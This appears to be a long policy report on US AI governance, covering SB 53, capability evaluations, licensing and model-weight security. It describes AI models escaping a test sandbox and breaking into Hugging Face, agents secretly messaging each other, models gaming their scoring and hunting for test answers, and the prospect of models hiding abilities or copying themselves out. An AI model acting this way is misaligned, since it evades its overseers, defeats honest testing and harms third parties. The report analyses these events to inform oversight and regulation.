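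Legislators adopted only part of what Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed. SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which resemble the safety plans and safety cases in the TIME article. It does not require them to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour, or to tell the public about new capabilities while a model is still in development. The law does protect whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger in other work may not qualify. The narrower eligibility is a serious loss because the law has no audits and Ball had relied on whistleblowers to enforce it.

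### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first stricter than California's law. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* noted that New York planned to require reports of potential serious harm before any incident happened. New York's governor can ask for amendments before signing a bill, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring the two laws closer together. She did, and signed the act in December 2025, though it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In mid-2026, Illinois passed SB 315, a similar law that also requires audits.

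Dean Ball called the three states' transparency language "remarkably similar" in a June 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states may set a de facto national standard, because many developers will probably follow the strictest common rule everywhere. Support for transparency rules also extends beyond people who generally favour regulation. The conservative American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

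The federal government could still override, or preempt, these laws, but Congress has not done so, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the Justice Department's AI litigation task force is targeting California's laws, among others. A House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, known as GAAIA, would go further than SB 53 by requiring an independent assessment of developers. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected dysfunction in Washington to stop it. Ball supports a federal law too, but thinks advocates of preemption are wrong to concentrate on the safety laws, where the states agree, and neglect hundreds of inconsistent state laws on subjects such as deepfakes.

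### Why it appeals across forecasts

Transparency rules easily satisfy the threshold rule, because large developers already write most of the documents and the direct cost is low. The rules also produce evidence. Anthropic argues that views differ on whether AI could become catastrophic, and that disclosure can help policymakers decide whether more regulation is needed. Worried people and sceptics can both support the rules, because each group expects the disclosures to confirm its view.

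The rules also leave later choices open, which matters most to Ball. He told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules are hard to undo. Nobody knew, for example, whether future AI systems would learn new skills by reading ever more text at once or by continuously changing their own weights. He thought the second kind would need very different governance, and he did not want a law to assume either one. Knowing how companies measure and limit risks would help in governing both.

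He said more broadly that measures including transparency, identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power, and usage monitoring each help in "a huge number of different worlds", including one where AI amounts to very good chatbots. A company thinks harder about safety when it must publish its plans, and courts can consider those plans when someone sues over a harm.

The claim is weaker for the future that worries Kokotajlo most, in which AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. A disclosure would then help only if someone could interpret it and act before the next model arrived. Disclosure could also do harm by reassuring people too much. Newsom warned that SB 1047 might create a "false sense of security", and the same concern applies to a law that requires less.

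### Objections and replies

Critics of regulation often worry about the burden on small companies. SB 53 largely addresses this concern with a revenue threshold, described in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan had proposed going further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), arguing that laws should cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or their uses. A start-up with little revenue would then avoid most of the paperwork, although it could still build something dangerous.

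Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Ball shared this concern and said there could be "too much transparency", though he thought AI was far from that point. The TIME proposal addressed it by allowing redactions and asking companies to report what a model can do, not how they built it. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and are not published. This protects sensitive details, but outside researchers and voters may learn nothing.

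Enforcement is a bigger problem. SB 53 holds companies to their own published commitments, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointed out that the state has no systematic way to check whether they comply. It must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A $1 million fine is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

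A company might also comply only on paper. Kokotajlo expected the first safety cases to be thin. He thought a paragraph saying GPT-4 was too limited to take over the world would have been enough for that model. He expected the public to demand better answers as models improved, which would push companies to produce real evidence even if no regulator graded it. Moses doubts this is happening, and argues that developers consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information in their own reports. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Ball and Kokotajlo in 2024, liked their proposals but doubted that companies would follow them in good faith, and wanted compulsory outside testing as well.

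### The incident the law missed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An official from the Office of Emergency Services confirmed at a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

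The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face reported the breach and OpenAI later connected it to its own test. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity much earlier, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed unauthorised access by their own AI systems, which SB 53 did not cover either. The most important disclosures of the law's first year were therefore voluntary.

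Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. These claims are the strongest evidence for the complaint that transparency rules take the place of stronger ones. But both are judgements about a law that never took effect, and Wiener has an obvious interest in it. SB 1047 was also no longer available, because Newsom had already vetoed it, while SB 53 was a bill that he and Wiener could agree on.

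The weaker law has not prevented further action. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53 after the hack. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. He asked for recommendations by mid-November on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, CalMatters, 2026). California has also passed a law creating government-approved auditors, but using them is voluntary for companies.

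These steps fit Kokotajlo's hope that better information would lead to stronger rules, except that the information came mostly from sources other than the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on which Ball advised, still defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter policies. It recommends that California ensure the government hears about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

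Ball and Kokotajlo still agree more about gathering information than about how to use it. In June 2026, as he prepared to join OpenAI, Ball welcomed the spread of independent auditing and was open to letting companies coordinate a narrow slowdown without breaking competition law. Kokotajlo's organisation has since called for a pause. Ball also expects companies to make their most consequential decisions before they release a model, when rules triggered by release do not yet apply. The first proposal in the TIME article, public notice of new capabilities during development, would address part of that problem, but SB 53 left it out.

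## Dangerous capability evaluations

Disclosure laws make companies publish what they know about their models, but someone has to test the models first. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a major cyberattack. Experts strongly support these tests, as the surveys showed, but there is much less agreement on who should run them and what should happen when a model shows a dangerous capability.

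### From threat to decision

An evaluator starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how AI would help them do it. The evaluator then designs tasks that stand in for that harm, tries to get the AI model's best performance on them, and scores its attempts. Finally, someone compares the score with a threshold and decides what to do about the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, published a clear example of a dangerous capability evaluation on 1 December 2026. The threat was an AI system that breaks into a well-defended company without human help. In April the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its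 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest range, Zero Energy, where the designers had planted no weak route for a model to find.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task, which is set in the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network keeps the corporate, management and research systems apart, protects internal traffic with signatures or encryption, and runs software that monitors individual computers for malicious activity. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login credentials, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. The evaluators gave the models that goal and no other guidance.

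The institute tested OpenAI's models without the cyber safeguards that public users encounter, because a model's refusal to attack is little evidence of whether it could. Performance also depends on how much time and computing power a model gets, and on the software that connects it to its tools. The institute thought that better software, more time or computing power, or a human guide could have improved the results.

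Scoring was simple, because each run either captured the administrator's credentials or failed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

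The five hours in the headline came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Twelve runs is also a small sample. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would solve all 12 in about one of every twenty such tests.

Pass-or-fail scoring can make progress look more sudden than it is. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than a jump from 0% to 100%.

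The threshold came from OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical", the top level, if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

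OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though the model had the highest danger rating in the company's system. The rating determined which safeguards the company used and who got fuller access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI tightened its safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. The institute tested GPT-6.2 from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety document for the model on 17 November. The public saw the institute's results two weeks later.

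### What the range leaves out

Zero Energy had automated defences but nobody watching for intruders or responding to them. The institute had switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they were more like an intruder who already has a foothold than one starting from outside. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud login services that most organisations rely on. Thesis9 points out that the small size gives a model fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

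The result is good evidence that a model with a foothold in a hardened network can move through it unaided for less than $200, but weak evidence about whether the model would avoid being detected and stopped. Exercises on real organisations suggest that this depends heavily on the defenders. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends teams to attack organisations that want to learn their weaknesses. In one exercise that CISA describes, the defenders noticed nothing throughout the first phase, while the team reached the most sensitive systems and moved on to a partner organisation. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes another in which the defenders quickly contained the initial intrusion, although an attacker with a trusted login would still have had ways in.

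### If-then commitments

Evaluations influence decisions mainly through if-then commitments, in which a company or government says in advance what it will do if a model shows a certain ability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares three companies' versions: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical ratings, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. All three companies commit to halting work on a model or withholding it if it crosses a threshold before the required safeguards are ready, and they name the people who decide.

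People with different forecasts can agree on such commitments. Suppose a company promises to spend $1 billion on safeguards if any of its models can carry out a major cyberattack on its own. Someone who puts the chance of that at 2% expects the promise to cost $20 million, while someone who puts it at 60% expects $600 million. Both can support the promise as long as they think the spending would be justified if the ability appeared. Mengesha similarly argues that people who cannot agree on probabilities can still disclose how they would respond to evidence of harm.

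But the promises have gaps. Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them, so one careless company could loosen the rules for others. The policies focus on preventing harm and give little guidance on how organisations should respond together if prevention fails. None includes a clear plan for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further.

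Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to a set of scenarios. The registry could reveal, for example, that two organisations were each relying on the other to act. But Mengesha expects companies to resist, because they often prefer to keep their plans vague to strengthen their position with regulators and competitors.

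### Different reasons for the same test

People with the superintelligence view want evaluations because testing could reveal, while there is still time to act, that an AI system can evade human control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the question whose answer would most narrow the gap between worried people and sceptics was whether testers would find such abilities by 2030.

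People with the normal-technology view can also use tests to expose exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor built CRUX partly because success on tidy tasks may be weak evidence that AI can do real work. Evaluations also help defenders, which fits their emphasis on resilience. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using leading models to search a copy of its research platform for configuration errors. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

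Under the national-competition view, test results are first of all for the national security establishment, which wants to know what American models can do to an adversary and what foreign models could do to the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June 2026 executive order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

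People who favor open development can accept testing as an alternative to licensing, because publishing the results warns users and defenders without restricting who may build or share a model. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that safety requires open collaboration and broad access to AI for every defender. Evaluations can contribute to that if their results are public, but a government could also use them to justify restricting access.

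The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that people who want AI to advance quickly and people who want it to advance slowly share a problem, because nobody can yet measure how fast it is advancing and the public has to rely mostly on what developers choose to disclose. The author helped develop the outside verification system that the op-ed promotes, but the point about measurement holds without that system.

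These reasons lead people to want different tests. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model could do removes its safeguards and gives it plenty of time. An evaluator who wants to check a company's claims about a product needs realistic conditions, including safeguards and active defenders. Intelligence agencies have reason to keep their methods secret, while advocates of openness want anyone to be able to repeat the test. Zero Energy was much better for finding the most a model could do than for checking a company's claims.

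### Voluntary testing and licensing in practice

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

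The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that it creates the benchmark a mandatory system would need. This combination may have made the order easier to accept, since opponents of licensing could point to the disclaimer and supporters could see the benchmark as a first step.

The disclaimer soon looked less reassuring. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI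 objected to making this process the long-term default.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* came to a similar conclusion and noted that the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it. Officials used export-control law, not the order, against Anthropic, so the order alone cannot explain what happened. But a company that has seen a rival lose access to its own market has good reason to treat an official request as a requirement.

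People with very different politics criticized the practice. The free-market James Madison Institute warned that a government with the power to delay a company's revenue could extract concessions, including limits on speech. RANE warned that restrictions on American models could help Chinese competitors. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to how it had done so. These critics agreed that officials should not make up the rules case by case, but not on whether proper rules should include a power to block releases.

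That power would probably need a new law. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no plausible basis in statute, and the order cites no such basis.

Two agreements later in the year added promises of outside scrutiny. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

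On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

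| Arrangement | Which result counts as dangerous | Who tests | Can a result block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Each company sets its own thresholds | The company, often with outside testers | Yes, if the company keeps its promise |
| June 2026 executive order | The NSA's director sets a classified threshold | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | No |
| US practice since June 2026 | Unpublished | Federal agencies | Officials have restricted models from two companies |
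| White House Accord | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | Auditors the companies hire | No binding power |
| Paris Call | No common limit | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No |

The order's threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon or was likely to escape its developer's control would not necessarily meet it. The threshold leaves out the danger that people with the superintelligence view care about most.

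Who should run the tests is just as contentious. Government testers can use classified knowledge and are not paid by the developer, but they rely on it for access. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute committed early to automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release. SmarterX reports that Ball wants the government to certify private auditors, who would check each company against its own published safety framework, instead of having officials approve individual models. The federal bill GAAIA also relies on outside verifiers. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) doubts that such verifiers would be as independent as they sound.

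### Who has to prove what

Even if everyone accepts the test and the tester, people can draw different conclusions from the same score. Suppose a test correctly flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If someone's estimate before the test is p, their estimate after the model is flagged should be

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

A sceptic who starts at 2% and a worried person who starts at 50% would then reach these estimates:

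| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2% | 50% |
| If the test flags the model | 16% | 90% |
| If the model passes | 0.2% | 10% |

The burden of proof can matter more than the result of an evaluation. If the government may block a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, the worried person would block the flagged model and the sceptic would release it. If the developer must instead show that the chance of danger is below 5%, both would hold back the flagged model, and the worried person would hold back even a model that passed.

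When OpenAI assessed Astra before release, it took the burden of proof on itself and announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. The executive order instead puts the burden on the government, which has to decide that a model is capable enough for the order to apply. Kapoor and Narayanan want a strong justification for any extraordinary intervention, so they would require even more of the government before it restricted a release.

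A shared, visible threshold would make cooperation easier, because even people who want to cooperate can fail to do so when they don't know where the threshold is. Mengesha cites climate change experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when players did not know how much was enough. A classified threshold could have a similar effect on AI companies, since none can tell how close its competitors are to it.

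### Weaknesses of testing

An evaluation can miss some of a model's abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the institute notes that more time or different prompts might have changed that. Sol also took part in the real intrusion of July 2026, although a more capable model did most of the work and many copies of both shared discoveries. Failure in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless outside it. Evaluators can respond by trying several methods, giving models larger budgets and setting thresholds well below the danger point. All of these raise the cost of testing, and low thresholds will also flag more harmless models.

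Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In July's evaluation, some of OpenAI's models guessed how they were being scored and changed their behaviour to score higher. A model that expected a high score to lead to restrictions might instead hide its ability. Evaluators can look for this behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI built its most sensitive monitoring for it only after it knew what to look for.

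A pass may give false assurance if officials and customers treat it as proof of safety. Mengesha cites Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who found that even sophisticated capability tests fail to capture how risk develops in the real world. The institute tries to keep people from overreading a pass by calling its result "a floor, not a ceiling". Officials may still treat a pass as proof of safety if the law requires nothing more.

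Testing the model alone also leaves out how people will use it. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the public version much harder to misuse than the one in Zero Energy, though it still failed to refuse about one in twelve requests. Advocates of regulating uses would go further and leave the models themselves mostly unregulated. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, these advocates argue that this lets developers experiment without licences and detailed technical standards. But rules on use would not have prevented July's intrusion, because the models that carried it out were inside OpenAI at the time.

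Evaluation work can also make models more capable. A developer could use a realistic network with a clear test of success to train hacking ability as well as measure it. Public details about a test also help models cheat. Some of the agents in July found the paper and code for their own test online and used them to look for answers. Keeping a benchmark secret, as the executive order does, reduces both problems but prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark is any good.

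### The July 2026 intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion began with a kind of test that almost everyone supports. OpenAI had turned off some of its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could exploit software flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions and obtained some private data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to the design of the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the agents had no good way to give up. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but thought the scoring also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not, so much of the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

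The company also missed chances to stop it. In late May, staff had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what that meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had also raised an alert on 27 June.

Evaluations can therefore do harm. A defender of testing could plausibly reply that the agents first learned to communicate and evade restrictions during training, so a company that never ran the test might have had the same trouble later, with customers involved. Even so, the test gave the agents an aggressive goal, fewer safeguards and a great deal of computing power. A weak model cannot break out, so the risk also grows with the ability being tested and is greatest when the evaluation can reveal the most.

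One can still claim, more narrowly, that evaluations do more good than harm if the evaluator can contain the model. The need for containment makes evaluations more demanding than they first appear. OpenAI accepted slower research so that it could have stricter controls, and has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Switching off the internet, as the AI Security Institute did for Zero Energy, is not enough by itself, since OpenAI's models had no direct access either.

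People drew different lessons from the incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and emphasised stronger safeguards. Delangue said it proved that no company could make AI safe by working in secret. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning. METR, which took part in the investigation, wants independent researchers to have deep access after serious incidents to trace the causes back to training and judge whether the developer's fixes will work. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In November, OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra four days after the institute finished testing the model.

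## Information security for model weights

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can withhold the model, but only as long as nobody steals the weights, since anyone who has them can run it. The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

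### What a thief would gain

GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, $1,000 buys about 150 million words of output. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

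A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. A company can ban abusive customers and filter out requests for help with weapons, but only on computers it controls. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the highest level of AI security, points out in a conference talk that someone with the weights can also remove the safety training (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

Nobody can reverse a leak of model weights. A company can replace leaked passwords, but it cannot recall, repair or switch off a copy of a model on someone else's computer. RAND counts at least one permanent leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

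The weights of a leading model are very large, which helps the defender. If a company limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. The ideas behind a model are much harder to protect. Thiergart notes that an important algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code, which an engineer can memorize. In a later report, RAND proposed separate security levels for such secrets.

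### RAND's five levels

RAND defined each security level (SL) by the attackers it should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, an insider-threat programme |
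| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through an employee. The higher security levels therefore require independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

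RAND's experts mostly agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2. They disagreed completely about whether the strongest attackers could be stopped. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The most controversial measures were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture the most.

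### How far companies have got

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a speaker who had left Anthropic two years earlier recalled that the company's security effort had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them at roughly SL3. Both estimates come from outsiders, and companies keep many details of their defences private.

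*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page company document, explains that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of unknown software flaws. Anthropic thinks no leading developer can yet stop those attackers.

Some people doubt that the company meets even the lower standard. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that protection against corporate spies must include protection against spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That would be difficult because Anthropic relies on large cloud companies for computing power. There have also been lapses that did not involve weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos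 Preview, which they had access to for about two weeks.

Protecting weights is a standard part of company safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found it in 11 policies, while only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The policies differ widely on protection against state attackers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted such protection. Google DeepMind's plans went up to SL4, but only for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI had said nothing about future security.

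Anthropic then weakened its own promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that since February 2026 the company has treated SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and no longer as its own commitment. Anthropic argued that a developer that slowed down alone to meet a high standard would fall behind less careful ones. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps this arrangement and commits the company only to maintaining or improving its existing protections. The practical change may be smaller than it looks, because the old commitment had an escape clause in case competitors did not meet similar standards.

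In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It thinks its AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, several months before that target. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In November it delayed training its next model, partly to improve security.

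### Why people with different worldviews want it

People with the superintelligence view think a stolen model could help someone build weapons or start a secret AI project. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, said the company worried about this much more than about its intellectual property. Theft could also defeat a slowdown, because the thief could continue from the point where the developer paused. Some of the controls that keep thieves out would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers. Thiergart thinks such containment could hold a superintelligence for a while, but not indefinitely.

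People with the national-competition view want to keep American models away from rivals, above all China. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to protect AI systems that are becoming part of the US economy and military. Thiergart gives a reason for security that would hold even if China caught up. Once AI speeds up AI research, a few weeks' delay could decide who leads, so each side would have more reason to sabotage the other's models. Good security makes both theft and tampering harder.

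Companies have a commercial reason to secure model weights, whatever they believe about catastrophe. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model doesn't want a competitor to get it for free, and neither do its investors. People with the normal-technology view can support security as ordinary protection of property and customers. People with the open-development view can support it too, at least until a developer decides to publish a model, since tampering would also harm those who download it.

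### How better security could do harm

Whether stronger security helps depends partly on who has the lead and what they do with it. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a reckless one. It could spend several of those months testing its next model and still be first. If the reckless company steals its weights, the careful company no longer has that time. If the reckless company is ahead instead, the same security stops more careful companies from catching up by copying its weights.

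Better security can also encourage racing by making it more valuable to win. Suppose a powerful model is worth $100 billion to a company that has it alone, and $40 billion if a thief has it too. With an 80% chance of theft, the model's expected value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40, or $52 billion. If better security cuts that chance to 10%, the expected value rises to $94 billion, and the company has reason to spend much more on building the model first. Weak security can encourage racing too, because a leader that expects its model to be stolen will hurry to build the next one. Which effect is stronger depends on how much companies fear theft and how much they value being the only one with the model.

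Strict security may hide dangerous work. If only a few dozen people can examine a model, fewer people will notice a problem or be able to report it, and the company has a respectable reason to turn away outside researchers. Strict security also leaves a small group in control of a very powerful tool. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this concentration of control by recommending that companies at the highest capability threshold restrict every insider, including the chief executive. Such rules would make abuse by one person harder but would not give the public any say over what the company does.

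The highest levels also create large practical problems. Thiergart doubts that companies could use the US government's clearance system, because it is slow and much of their technical staff is foreign. Few engineers would move to a remote data centre, and separating teams as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow research too much. She is unsure whether a company could serve customers at all under SL5. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is meant to reduce these problems with rules specific to AI data centres. If companies need the government's help to reach SL5, officials would probably gain influence over the models, which supporters of a national project might welcome but opponents of concentrated power would not.

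### Secure weights and open research

Daniel Kokotajlo fears both the theft of model weights and secrecy in AI development. In 2025 he argued that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. A few insiders would have to find every flaw in the system's alignment without help from most of the world's experts, and they would gain enormous power before anyone outside could object.

His organisation, the AI Futures Project, tried to reconcile the two fears in a transparency plan for its 2026 *AI 2040* scenario. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development and would check each other's data centres. Companies would protect weights even against states, but almost all code, experiments and training records would be open to the public. Anyone could buy computing time to study unfinished models inside the secure sites. A limit of about one megabyte per second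 on outgoing data would let researchers publish their methods but make smuggling out a model very slow.

This would give up most algorithmic secrecy. The group compared three versions of the plan and estimated very roughly how much algorithmic progress would leak to others:

| Arrangement | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Almost all research is public | 67% |
| Research stays inside secure sites, with partly redacted reports | 47% |
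| Researchers stay on site and cannot send information out | 14% |

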